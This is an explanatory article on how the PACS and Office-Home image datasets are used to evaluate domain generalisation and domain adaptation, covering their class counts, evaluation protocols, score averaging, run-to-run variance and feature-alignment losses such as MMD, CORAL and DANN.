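# Domain generalisation across art styles: how PACS and Office-Home are used and what their results show

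## What are PACS and Office-Home, and what is a visual domain?

PACS and Office-Home are public collections of labelled images, each showing its own set of object types in four ways. PACS has photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, and takes its name from their initials. Office-Home has artistic pictures, clipart, product shots and everyday photographs. Researchers train an image classifier (a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes) on some of these groups and test it on another, to find out whether what it learned about dogs, for example, depends on the style of its training pictures.

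Both datasets date from 2017, which is old for this field, but researchers still use them. Cadet, Nowak and Chin (2026) ran experiments on both in *RADAR*, and *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) uses PACS to test classification under changed conditions.

The underlying problem predates PACS and Office-Home. Most learning algorithms rely on the assumption that test images come from the same source as training images, and accuracy can fall sharply when they don't. *Domain Generalization*, a survey by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), includes a well-known example from Torralba and Efros. A classifier for people, trained on the photo collection Caltech101, reached 99.6% accuracy on Caltech101 but only 11.8% on the same task with LabelMe, which is also a collection of photos.

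### Domains and style shift

Zhou and colleagues define a domain as a joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ over images $X$ and labels $Y$. It helps to split this into two factors:

$$P(X,Y) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$$

$P(Y)$ is how often each class occurs, and $P(X \mid Y)$ is what pictures of a given class look like. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021), another survey, uses "domain" for the data sampled from such a distribution. This is closer to daily practice, where a domain is a folder of pictures and the distribution is an idealised description of how they were collected.

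PACS includes the class "dog" in four styles. A photograph of a dog shows fur texture, natural colour, shading and usually some background, such as a lawn. A painting keeps much of the colour but replaces the fur texture with brushwork. A cartoon has flat colours, heavy outlines and often exaggerated proportions, and a sketch has only lines. The classes are the same in all four styles, but $P(X \mid \text{dog})$ changes a great deal, which is called a style shift. A classifier that learned to recognise dogs by their fur will fail on the sketch, while one that learned the arrangement of ears, muzzle and legs could still recognise it.

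Domains can also differ without a change in style. The standard comparison is VLCS, a benchmark whose domains are four photo datasets (Pascal VOC 2007, LabelMe, Caltech101 and SUN09). Zhou and colleagues describe these domains as differing in viewpoint and in scene, from urban to rural.

### Backbones, linear probes and fine-tuning

Researchers rarely train a classifier on these collections from nothing. Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, the paper that introduced Office-Home, give the usual reason: there are too few images to train a deep network with millions of adjustable weights. So they start from a backbone, a network that already turns images into useful features. If $x$ is an image and $\varphi$ the backbone, the features are a list of numbers $z = \varphi(x)$, and a linear classifier on top computes one score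 per class,

$$s = Wz + b,$$

and picks the class with the highest score.

The backbone gets its weights from pretraining on a larger collection of images. Supervised pretraining uses images labelled by people, usually ImageNet, which has over a million images, mostly photographs. Self-supervised pretraining uses no labels or captions. One common method crops and recolours an image in two different ways, then trains the network to give both copies similar features while keeping the features of different images apart. Cadet and colleagues used one self-supervised backbone, DINOv3, along with CLIP, which is not self-supervised in this sense because it learned from images paired with captions.

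Suppose a model must recognise sketched dogs after training on photographed, painted and cartoon ones. With a linear probe, the researcher freezes $\varphi$ and trains only $W$ and $b$, so the result depends mostly on whether the pretrained features already place sketched dogs near other dogs. With fine-tuning, the researcher also trains $\varphi$, so the features can adapt to the task but can also overfit to the three training styles.

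Neither fine-tuning the whole network nor training only its last layer (a linear probe) is always better. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017), which introduced PACS, reports that AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, scored 62.3% on average with only the last layer trained and 67.1% with the whole network fine-tuned. But *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) found the opposite order in some domains of two larger benchmarks, DomainNet and NICO++, when the backbone was a ResNet-50 pretrained with labels. With self-supervised backbones, the linear probe did no better than fine-tuning. A score on PACS or Office-Home is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the backbone, its pretraining and which of the two procedures the researchers used.

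### What is in PACS

Li and colleagues built PACS from the seven classes that several existing sources had in common: dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. The photographs came from Caltech256, Sketchy and Google Images, the sketches from Sketchy and TU-Berlin, and the paintings and cartoons from Google Images. The dataset contains 9,991 images.

*Robust Domain Generalization for Multi-modal Object Recognition* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the size of each domain, and *Domain Generalization under Conditional and Label Shifts via Variational Bayesian Inference* (2021) breaks the numbers down by class. Their figures agree exactly.

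| Class | Photo | Art painting | Cartoon | Sketch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 189 | 379 | 389 | 772 |
| Elephant | 202 | 255 | 457 | 740 |
| Giraffe | 182 | 285 | 346 | 753 |
| Guitar | 186 | 184 | 135 | 608 |
| Horse | 199 | 201 | 324 | 816 |
| House | 280 | 295 | 288 | 80 |
| Person | 432 | 449 | 405 | 160 |
| Total | 1,670 | 2,048 | 2,344 | 3,929 |

The table shows that PACS images are unevenly spread across domains and classes, although *Towards Reliable Domain Generalization* (2023) calls the dataset "simple and balanced". Sketches make up 39% of the collection and photographs 17%. Within Sketch there are ten times as many horses as houses. People make up 26% of the photographs and 4% of the sketches.

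PACS does not isolate style completely, because the class proportions, $P(Y)$, change between domains along with the appearance of each class, $P(X \mid Y)$. *Contrastive ACE* (2021) shows a dog from each of the four domains, notes that the animal is large and well centred every time, and attributes the shift entirely to style. That seems about right for the appearance of a single class, but not for the whole dataset. People make up 21% of the images in the other three domains and houses 14%, but in Sketch those shares fall to 4% and 2%. If a classifier trained on the other three domains favours their common classes when uncertain, it will lose accuracy on Sketch for a reason unrelated to style.

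### Why photographs alone seemed too easy

Before PACS, researchers mostly tested domain generalisation on photographs, using VLCS or Office. The domains in Office are pictures from an online shop and photos from two kinds of camera. Li and colleagues had two complaints about this.

One was about motivation. Photographs are plentiful, so anyone who needs a classifier for a new kind of photograph can usually go and collect some. Sketches and particular styles of art are scarce, and no amount of money will produce more paintings by a dead painter. Those are the cases where a model has to carry over what it learned elsewhere. (Oddly enough, Sketch ended up as the largest domain in PACS and Photo as the smallest. The benchmark imitates scarcity by withholding the sketches from training.)

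The other complaint was that existing benchmarks were too easy, because features from deep networks had already closed much of the gap between one photo dataset and another. On VLCS, Li and colleagues pooled the source domains and fine-tuned AlexNet on them. This averaged 72.0%, against 68.6% for the best earlier method designed for domain generalisation. The comparison somewhat favours fine-tuning, since the earlier methods worked from fixed features and AlexNet could adjust its own. Still, Li and colleagues' own specialised method, which also trained the whole network, beat plain fine-tuning by less than a tenth of a point.

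VLCS is "too easy" in the sense that changing domain causes only a small part of the error. The score itself, 72% on five classes, is not high. Many of the mistakes would remain even if the training and test photographs came from the same dataset, and no domain generalisation method can be expected to fix those.

### How Li and colleagues measured the shift

To support the claim that PACS is harder in the way that matters for domain generalisation, Li and colleagues compared it with VLCS using one measure computed from features and another computed from accuracies.

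For the feature measure, they passed every image in a domain through a network pretrained on ImageNet and took the activations at its seventh layer, known as DeCAF7. They averaged these over the domain, which left a single vector per domain. A softmax (exponentiate each entry, then divide by the sum) turned that vector into positive numbers adding up to one, so that they could treat it as a probability distribution. Then they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution $p$ lies from another $q$:

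$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

It is zero when the two are identical and grows as they separate. With $n$ source domains and $m$ test domains, the shift is

$$D_{\text{shift}} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \lambda_i \,\mathrm{KL}(D_i^{s} \,\|\, D_j^{t}),$$

where the weight $\lambda_i$ allows for source domains of different sizes. Averaged over every choice of held-out domain, the figure for PACS was clearly higher than for VLCS. A two-dimensional plot of the features agreed: PACS images fell into separate clouds by domain, and VLCS images were mostly mixed together.

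The measure assumes that one average vector is an adequate description of a domain. Two domains can have the same average and very different spreads. The average also depends on the mix of classes. If $\bar z_{d,y}$ is the mean feature vector of class $y$ in domain $d$, the domain's mean is

$$\bar z_d = \sum_y P_d(y)\,\bar z_{d,y}.$$

The means of Photo and Sketch would differ even if a backbone gave each of the seven classes the same average features in both domains, because Photo has many people and Sketch has few. The weights $\lambda_i$ do not correct for this. The softmax step is also only a convenience. The activations are not probabilities, so the size of the divergence has no natural unit and is only useful for comparisons made with the same network.

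A more recent measure, from Cadet and colleagues, avoids some of these problems. They sample pairs of images evenly across pairs of classes, with some pairs from within one domain and some from across two. They track how the features of each pair move relative to one another through 13 successive layers, then compute how far the pattern for cross-domain pairs departs from the pattern for within-domain pairs, so ordinary variety inside a domain is the baseline. They also tested whether the measure ranks extra training domains by how much they improve accuracy. It was among the best three measures in seven of ten settings, which included text as well as images. The only such check on the 2017 divergence was the accuracy comparison published with it.

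Li and colleagues measured how much accuracy classifiers lose when they cross domains in PACS and VLCS. For each domain, they trained one classifier on that domain and another on the remaining domains, then tested both on that domain. The second classifier's accuracy was lower by an average of 20.2 percentage points for PACS and 10.0 for VLCS. They concluded that PACS offers twice the scope for methods that deal with domain shift.

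They state the main assumption themselves, which is that accuracy within a domain is an upper bound on what a cross-domain method could reach. This may not hold, because a classifier trained within Photo has at most 1,670 images to learn from, while one trained on the other three domains has 8,321, and five times the data could in principle make up for the wrong style. The loss also depends on the network, so a different backbone would give a different number. Saying "twice" also assumes that a point of accuracy means the same on a seven-class benchmark as on a five-class one. The factor of two is therefore best taken as a rough description of AlexNet in 2017, but the weaker conclusion, that PACS has the larger shift, looks safe because both measures and a look at the images support it.

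### What is in Office-Home

Office-Home has 65 classes of objects found in offices and homes, such as alarm clocks, backpacks, trash cans and webcams. Venkateswara and colleagues made it for unsupervised domain adaptation, in which the model may use unlabelled images from the test domain. They considered earlier collections too small for training and evaluating deep networks. Office has about 4,100 images, and its extension Office-Caltech has 2,533. Researchers later used Office-Home for domain generalisation as well.

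According to Voxel51's *Dataset Card for Office-Home*, a web crawler searched for around 120 kinds of object and collected over 100,000 images. The dataset's creators then removed images that did not show the object and dropped classes with too few examples. The Art and Real-World images came from sites such as DeviantArt and Flickr, the clipart came from several clipart sites, and the Product images all came from Amazon.

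The 2017 paper puts the total at around 15,500 images. Later users count 15,588, which matches the sum of the domain sizes in *Open Set Domain Adaptation with Vision-language models via Gradient-aware Separation* (2025). According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Office-Home*, the original file list also includes a "Clock" folder that does not exist, probably left over from before the makers settled on "Alarm Clock". Counting classes from that list therefore gives 66, one too many.

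| Domain | Images | Mean per class | Smallest class | Accuracy within the domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Art | 2,427 | 37 | 15 | 45.0% |
| Clipart | 4,365 | 67 | 39 | 54.0% |
| Product | 4,439 | 68 | 38 | 66.4% |
| Real-World | 4,357 | 67 | 23 | 59.7% |

The smallest class sizes and the accuracies in the table are from Venkateswara and colleagues; the means are each domain's total divided by 65. PACS averages about 357 images per class in each domain, and Office-Home averages 60. In the smallest Art class, one misclassified image changes the class's accuracy by almost seven percentage points.

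For the last column, Venkateswara and colleagues trained a linear classifier on frozen features from VGG-F, another ImageNet network, and tested it on other images from the same domain. This linear probe involved no domain shift, yet it classified less than half of the Art test images correctly. Features learned from photographs may suit paintings poorly. Art also has little more than half as many images per class as the other domains, so the probe had less to learn from, and we cannot separate the two explanations using these figures. Either way, domain shift is not the only reason for a low score on held-out Art.

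*Towards Reliable Domain Generalization* describes the differences between Office-Home's domains as subtler than those in PACS. For example, the Product and Real-World domains both consist of photographs. A mug on Amazon and a mug on someone's desk still differ in background, lighting and clutter, but hardly in style.

Art has the opposite problem. Venkateswara and colleagues describe it as artistic depictions "in the form of sketches, paintings, ornamentation, etc.", so it combines styles that PACS separates into Art painting and Sketch, and adds decorative objects. The formal definition allows this, since a mixture of several distributions is itself a distribution. But the mixture limits what can be learned about style from the scores, because a classifier could do well on the paintings in Art and badly on the sketches, and the difference would not show in the domain's single accuracy figure.

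## How does leave-one-domain-out evaluation work?

In leave-one-domain-out evaluation, the usual test on PACS and Office-Home, researchers train a classifier on all domains but one and measure its accuracy on the domain left out. They repeat this for each domain, training a new classifier each time. The accuracy figure for Art, for example, comes from a classifier trained without Art images. A method's score on PACS is therefore an average over four classifiers with different training data.

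### One run, step by step

If Sketch is the held-out domain, the photographs, paintings and cartoons become the source domains, with 6,062 images between them. The researcher trains on most of these images and sets the rest aside for validation, which helps to choose settings such as the learning rate. Li and colleagues used a 9:1 split, which leaves about 5,456 images for training and 606 for validation. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which introduced the DomainBed testing software, used an 80:20 split, which leaves about 4,850 and 1,212.

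The researcher then trains the classifier, usually from a pretrained backbone, and measures its accuracy on the sketches. Li and colleagues tested on all 3,929 sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz split every domain 80:20, including the held-out one, and tested on the 80% part, so their Sketch accuracy comes from about 3,143 images.

For the next run, the researcher discards this classifier, goes back to the pretrained backbone and holds out Cartoon instead. After four runs, each domain has been the test domain once and a source domain three times. (Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, despite its name, is something else: a rule for choosing settings that uses only the source domains.)

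### What the training minimises

Li and colleagues' basic training objective starts from the average loss within each source domain. If $D_i$ is the set of labelled training images in domain $i$, and $|D_i|$ is how many there are, this average is

$$L_i(\Theta)=\frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_i}\ell\big(f(x\mid\Theta),\,y\big).$$

Training then looks for the weights that make the mean of these averages over the $S$ source domains as small as possible:

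$$\min_{\Theta}\;\frac{L_1(\Theta)+\dots+L_S(\Theta)}{S}.$$

Here $f$ is the network, $\Theta$ is its weights, $x$ is an image and $y$ is its label. The loss $\ell$ is normally the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. For a picture of a dog, if the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if it gives 0.1, the loss is about 2.3.

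Because the second formula takes a plain mean over domains, every source domain has the same weight whatever its size. When Photo is held out, sketches make up 47% of the source images but get only a third of the weight, and each painting counts almost twice as much as each sketch. Researchers get this weighting by drawing the same number of images from each source domain at every training step. Li and colleagues drew 64 per domain.

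Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the standard name for ordinary training without any special method for domain shift. Strictly speaking, ERM pools the source images and weights them all equally, but the baseline called ERM in DomainBed takes one batch from every source domain. The two versions differ slightly on a dataset like PACS, whose domains vary in size.

### From four accuracies to one

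Kritikos, Spanos and Voulodimos (2026), in *CrossFlowDG*, give the usual formula for the final score. If $R_{\setminus i}$ is the accuracy on domain $i$ of the classifier trained on all the others, the domain average over $N$ domains is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_{\setminus i}.$$

For ERM on PACS with a ResNet-50 backbone, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report 88.1% on art paintings, 78.0% on cartoons, 97.8% on photographs and 79.1% on sketches:

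$$\frac{88.1+78.0+97.8+79.1}{4} \approx 85.7.$$

This isn't the share of PACS images that the four classifiers got right. For that, each accuracy has to count in proportion to the size of its domain:

$$\frac{2048(88.1)+2344(78.0)+1670(97.8)+3929(79.1)}{9991} \approx 83.8.$$

The pooled figure is almost two points lower because sketches are 39% of the images but only a quarter of the domain average. In the domain average, one photograph counts 2.4 times as much as one sketch. On Office-Home, the pooled figure is higher. The same study's ERM accuracies there are 62.7% for Art, 53.4% for Clipart, 76.5% for Product and 77.3% for Real-World, which give a domain average of 67.5% and a pooled figure of 68.1%. Pooling raises the figure because Art, a hard domain, has only 16% of the images and so counts for less.

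The domain average is the more sensible choice for measuring how well a method copes with a new style. It treats each held-out style as one trial, so it shouldn't matter that PACS happens to contain more sketches than photographs. Within a domain, though, every image counts equally, so a classifier that missed all 80 sketched houses would lose only two points on Sketch and half a point on the domain average.

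### How one domain can change the ranking

Li and colleagues compared nine methods on PACS in 2017. The last column below is the average of the other three domains when Photo is left out.

| Method | Art painting | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average | Without Photo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVM | 55.39 | 52.86 | 82.83 | 43.89 | 58.74 | 50.71 |
| LRE-SVM | 59.74 | 52.81 | 85.53 | 37.89 | 58.99 | 50.15 |
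| 1HNN | 59.10 | 57.89 | 89.86 | 50.31 | 64.29 | 55.77 |
| D-MTAE | 60.27 | 58.65 | 91.12 | 47.86 | 64.48 | 55.59 |
| Low-rank, fixed features | 61.40 | 57.16 | 89.68 | 50.38 | 64.65 | 56.31 |
| uDICA | 64.57 | 64.54 | 91.78 | 51.12 | 68.00 | 60.08 |
| Deep-All | 63.30 | 63.13 | 87.70 | 54.07 | 67.05 | 60.17 |
| DSN | 61.13 | 66.54 | 83.25 | 58.58 | 67.37 | 62.08 |
| Low-rank, full network | 62.86 | 66.97 | 89.50 | 57.51 | 69.21 | 62.45 |

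The first six methods work on fixed features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and the last three train the network itself. SVM is a linear classifier, and 1HNN is a neural network with one hidden layer. uDICA projects the features to make the source domains more alike. Deep-All, the baseline, is an AlexNet fine-tuned in the ordinary way. DSN, which comes from domain adaptation, learns one set of features that the domains share and another that is specific to each. Li and colleagues' own low-rank method builds the network's weights from a shared part and a part for each source domain, and uses only the shared part on the test domain.

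uDICA beats Deep-All on the domain average, by 68.00 to 67.05. Without Photo the order flips, to 60.08 against 60.17. A gap of 0.09 is best read as a tie, especially as the table has no measure of random variation, but it follows that uDICA's lead of nearly a point comes entirely from photographs. The case of DSN is clearer. It trails uDICA by 0.6 points on the domain average and leads by 2.0 without Photo. Pooling all the images, with Photo still included, is also enough to put DSN ahead, by about 65.1% to 63.8%.

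A reader who chose a method for sketches and cartoons by average score would have picked uDICA over DSN, even though uDICA scored more than seven points lower on Sketch.

### Why Photo is the least informative domain to hold out

Li and colleagues attribute uDICA's result to its features, which came unaltered from a network trained to recognise photographs. When Photo is the held-out domain, the classifier trains on no PACS photographs, but the "unseen" style is still the one its backbone has learned best, from a very large number of ImageNet photographs.

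Fine-tuning can reduce accuracy when Photo is held out. The small network on fixed features (1HNN) scores 89.9% on Photo, while Deep-All, which adapts the whole network to paintings, cartoons and sketches, scores 87.7%. Deep-All is ahead by about four or five points on each of the other three domains. Holding out Photo mostly tests whether training on other styles has degraded features that already worked. This is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether a classifier works on a style absent from its training data. Li and colleagues also point out that holding out Photo has the least practical use.

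Kritikos and colleagues describe accuracy on Photo as largely saturated, with recent methods frequently above 99%. Only three of the 17 methods in their own comparison exceed 99%, all with newer backbones than ResNet-50, but all 17 fall between 96.4% and 99.7% on Photo, compared with 74.5% to 88.8% on Sketch. The best method on Photo beats the second best by 0.3 points, or about five photographs.

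### Fewer source domains

Accuracy on the held-out domain depends on the training domains as well as the test domain. A standard run always trains on the other three domains, which makes their influence hard to see, so some researchers train on fewer.

The extreme case is a single source. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *PAPT++*, trained on each domain alone, tested on the remaining three and averaged those three accuracies, then averaged over the four choices of source. If $R_{i\to j}$ is the accuracy on domain $j$ after training on domain $i$, the score is

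$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_{i\to j}.$$

Tables of these results have the same four column headings as leave-one-domain-out tables, but each column names the domain used for training. With ResNet-50, Xu and colleagues list ERM at 79.9% for Art, 79.9% for Cartoon, 48.1% for Photo and 59.6% for Sketch, an average of 66.9%. Photo is the highest column in leave-one-domain-out tables but the lowest here, which shows that the easiest style to recognise is also the worst to learn from, at least for a backbone already trained on many photographs.

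The classifier trained on photographs scores low partly because it is the only one not tested on photographs, but this can't be the main reason. Even if the classifier trained on paintings got every photograph right, it would have to average about 70% on cartoons and sketches to reach its overall 79.9%. The classifier trained on photographs averaged 48.1% on paintings, cartoons and sketches.

On Office-Home, Xu and colleagues list ERM's accuracy as 54.5% with one source and 67.0% with three, both with ResNet-50. The single-source figure may be unreliable, because another method in the same table, CORAL, has exactly the same accuracy as ERM in every column, which looks like a copying error. Going from one source to three makes the training images more varied but also roughly triples their number, so this comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from variety.

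*Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026) includes a more systematic test, in which a ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50) was trained on one, two or three source domains. A fourth condition raised the number to six by blending the feature statistics of pairs of sources. The outcome measure was the error on the test domain minus the average training error on the sources. This gap usually shrank as the number of sources grew. With Photo as the PACS test domain, however, the results fluctuated randomly, as one might expect if performance there depends mostly on the backbone's pretraining. With Clipart as the Office-Home test domain, the number of sources made less difference. The gap can also narrow because the network fits its training images less well, so a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy on the new style.

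### Single-source figures from different papers

Single-source results are particularly hard to compare between papers. For ERM on PACS with ResNet-18, Xu and colleagues list an average of 49.3%. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization*, list 57.8%. *Humanoid-inspired Causal Representation Learning for Domain Generalization* (2025), which calls the protocol "leave-one-domain-in", lists 60.7%. These baselines span 11 points, even though the dataset, backbone and method name are the same. Zhang and colleagues' method beats the best earlier one in their table by 2.3 points, and an improvement of that size is meaningful only if the same researchers ran both methods under the same conditions.

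The figures for another method, RSC, contain a stranger discrepancy. Xu and colleagues report 41.6% with Photo as the source and 56.2% with Sketch, while Zhang and colleagues report the same two numbers swapped. Somebody probably copied them from a table with its columns in a different order. The average is 61.8% either way, so a reader who looked only at averages would not notice.

### Two sources and two test domains

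Cheng and Li (2026), in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, trained on two PACS domains and tested on the other two. Four domains allow six such splits. Their ERM results are:

| Training domains | Test domains | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Art, Cartoon | Photo, Sketch | 86.8% |
| Art, Photo | Cartoon, Sketch | 72.3% |
| Art, Sketch | Cartoon, Photo | 90.7% |
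| Cartoon, Photo | Art, Sketch | 83.5% |
| Cartoon, Sketch | Art, Photo | 84.8% |
| Photo, Sketch | Art, Cartoon | 83.0% |

A classifier trained on paintings and photographs and tested on sketches reaches 72.3% accuracy, while one trained on paintings and sketches and tested on photographs reaches 90.7%. Because the test domain changes along with the training domains, this difference does not by itself show that sketches are more useful than photographs for training alongside paintings.

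Cartoon is a test domain in both rows, so a fair comparison would use the accuracies on cartoons alone, but the table doesn't include them and they can't be calculated from it. If each figure is the plain mean of two domains, as Cheng and Li define their average, then the classifier trained on paintings and sketches must have scored at least 81.4% on cartoons, because it can't have scored more than 100% on photographs. The classifier trained on paintings and photographs could have scored anywhere from 44.7% to 100% on cartoons. Sketches may well help with cartoons, since both rely on outlines, but these numbers are compatible with no benefit.

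### Reporting the worst domain

The simplest remedy for most of these problems is to report the accuracy for every domain, as many papers do. Some also report the lowest one. Cheng and Li do so in another experiment, on handwritten digits. They trained on four versions of the images (clean, noisy, blurred and low-contrast) and tested on four others. ERM averaged 57.9% on the test versions, but it scored above 90% on rotated and thickened digits and only 9.8% on digits with inverted brightness, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

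PACS has milder examples of methods with similar averages but different results on individual domains. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's results, MLDG averages 84.8% and IRM 84.4%, but MLDG's worst domain is Sketch at 74.4%, while IRM's is Cartoon at 77.6%. In Kritikos and colleagues' comparison, GMoE averages 86.7% and SAGM 86.6%, but GMoE scores 74.5% on Sketch and SAGM 80.8%. GMoE makes up the difference on the other three domains. SAGM is arguably the safer choice when the next style is unknown.

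The worst-domain figure has drawbacks too. It depends on a single test domain, so it is less stable than an average of four. A domain can also come last because its images are hard to classify even without a domain shift, and the figure alone doesn't show whether the cause is this or a failure to generalise to the new style. The lowest accuracy is therefore best reported alongside the four separate figures rather than in place of them.

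### Spread between repeated runs

If a researcher repeats a run with a different random seed, the accuracy changes. The seed determines the starting weights of the new classification layer and the order of the training images, and often which images go into the validation set. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their whole study three times with new random choices throughout, including the settings they tried. For ERM on PACS they report these means and standard errors:

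| Art painting | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 88.1 ± 0.1 | 77.9 ± 1.3 | 97.8 ± 0.0 | 79.1 ± 0.9 | 85.7 ± 0.5 |

The average is steadier than its noisiest parts because each domain contributes only a quarter. If the four errors were independent, the standard error of the average would be

$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{0.1^2+1.3^2+0.0^2+0.9^2}\approx 0.4,$$

close to the reported 0.5. By this yardstick, MLDG's lead of 0.4 points over IRM is well within the noise. Even the gap of 3.2 points between their worst domains is not secure, since the standard error on MLDG's Sketch figure alone is 2.0.

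The number after "±" is a standard error in some papers and a standard deviation in others. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz give the standard error, which estimates how far the mean itself may be off. Zhang and colleagues repeated their single-source experiments ten times and give the standard deviation, which describes how much individual runs vary. Multiplying a standard error by the square root of the number of runs gives the standard deviation, so a standard error of 1.3 on Cartoon over three runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. For their own method's PACS average, Zhang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.33. If the ERM baselines vary similarly little, seeds can't explain the 11-point disagreement between papers, and it must come from differences in how the researchers trained.

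Three repeats are also too few for a reliable standard error. The ± 0.0 on Photo only means that the three results happened to agree to the first decimal. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) quotes the ERM figures from the 2021 version of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's paper as 84.7 ± 0.4 for paintings, 80.8 ± 0.6 for cartoons, 97.2 ± 0.3 for photographs and 79.3 ± 1.0 for sketches. Accuracy on paintings is 3.4 points lower than in the 2020 version, and accuracy on cartoons is 2.9 points higher. The change on paintings is about eight times what would be expected from the two standard errors, so either the set-up changed between the versions or the standard errors were too small. The average across domains fell from 85.7% to 85.5%.

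Repeated runs can't show how well a method would do on a fifth style. The four ERM accuracies from 2020 range from 78% to 98%, and the standard deviation between domains, about nine points, is far larger than the variation between seeds. The runs also aren't independent trials, because any two of the four classifiers share two of their three source domains. A thousand seeds would give a very precise average for these four styles, but an accuracy of 70% on woodcuts or stained glass still wouldn't be very surprising.

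## How does unsupervised domain adaptation differ?

Unlike domain generalisation, unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) trains a classifier on unlabelled images from the test domain (the target domain) as well as on labelled source images. UDA suits someone who has labelled photographs and wants to label a large set of drawings, while domain generalisation is for someone who doesn't yet know what kind of picture the classifier will be given.

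### The twelve Office-Home tasks

Venkateswara and colleagues made every ordered pair of different domains into a task, with one domain as the source and the other as the target. Four domains give twelve tasks. For Art → Clipart, the classifier trains on all 2,427 Art images with their labels and all 4,365 Clipart images without theirs. Its accuracy is the share of those same 4,365 Clipart images that it classifies correctly. If $A_{s\to t}$ is the accuracy for source $s$ and target $t$, the score for the dataset is

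$$\frac{1}{12}\sum_{s\neq t} A_{s\to t}.$$

The protocol has changed little since 2017. *VT-DUDA* (2026), which uses an image generator to make extra training pictures in the target style, still reports results on the same twelve tasks and their average, with a ResNet-50 classifier.

This set-up is transductive, meaning the classifier only has to label images it already had during training. An inductive test would use new images from the target domain. In *UDA-Bench*, Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker (2024) call it problematic to train and test on the same target images, because a method could overfit to them. They held back 10% of each Office-Home domain for testing instead.

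Testing on the same target images used in training seems to make little difference to measured accuracy. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, split each domain 80:20 and measured accuracy on both parts. Averaged over the methods that beat unadapted training, accuracy was 67.9% on the target images used in training and 67.5% on new ones. Averaging over classes instead of images, so that rare classes count as much as common ones, had a larger effect, lowering the second figure to 66.5%.

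Unsupervised domain adaptation has two common variants. Multi-source adaptation trains on labelled images from several domains, so Office-Home has four tasks instead of twelve when each target domain uses the other three as sources. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) covers both single-source and multi-source adaptation. Source-free adaptation trains a classifier on the source images, then adapts it without them. *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (2020) introduced one such method, SHOT, which adapts the classifier using only the target images. This is useful when privacy rules or storage limits prevent sharing the source data.

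PACS also serves for adaptation, though less often. *A Step Towards Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses both datasets.

### Matching the features of two domains

Most UDA methods add a second loss to the ordinary classification loss on the source images. Many of these second losses train the network to give source and target images similar features, in the hope that a classifier trained on the source features will also work on the target features.

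Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares averages. If $z_s$ and $z_t$ are the features of source and target images, and $\psi$ is a fixed nonlinear mapping, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\big\|\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(z_s)]-\mathbb{E}[\psi(z_t)]\,\big\|^2 .$$

Without $\psi$ this would only compare the mean feature vectors of the two domains, which can agree even if one domain is much more spread out. A suitable $\psi$ makes the comparison sensitive to spread and shape too. Nobody has to compute $\psi$ directly, because the expression equals

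$$\mathbb{E}[k(z_s,z_s')]+\mathbb{E}[k(z_t,z_t')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z_s,z_t)],$$

where $k$ is a similarity score for two images, close to 1 for near-identical features and close to 0 for distant ones. The loss is therefore large when images resemble others from their own domain more than they resemble images from the other domain. Venkateswara and colleagues applied it to the last three layers of their network, since earlier layers tend to learn generic features that transfer anyway.

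CORAL compares covariances, which describe how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, define the loss as

$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}}=\frac{1}{4d^2}\,\|C_S-C_T\|_F^2 ,$$

where $C_S$ and $C_T$ are the covariance matrices of the two domains, $d$ is the number of features, and the squared norm is the sum of the squared differences between matching entries. They point out that a network could bring this loss to zero by giving every image the same features, which would make classification impossible. The classification loss prevents this, so training has to balance the two.

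On Office, the older dataset with three domains, adding the CORAL loss to an ImageNet-trained network raised average accuracy from 70.1% to 72.1%. When Sun and Saenko set the loss's weight to zero for one of the tasks, the final distance between the two domains' covariances was more than 100 times larger than with the loss, evidently because ordinary fine-tuning had pushed the domains apart.

### Adversarial alignment

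DANN, short for domain-adversarial neural network, replaces the fixed formula with a second classifier. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, attach two classifiers to one backbone. The first predicts the class of each source image. The second, the domain classifier, predicts whether an image comes from the source or the target, which needs no class labels. The full objective is

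$$L_{\text{class}}-\lambda_d\,L_{\text{domain}} .$$

Training adjusts the backbone's weights to reduce this objective, which means classifying source images well and making the domain classifier fail. It adjusts the domain classifier's weights to reduce $L_{\text{domain}}$. If the domain classifier ends up no better than chance, it cannot distinguish the features of the two domains.

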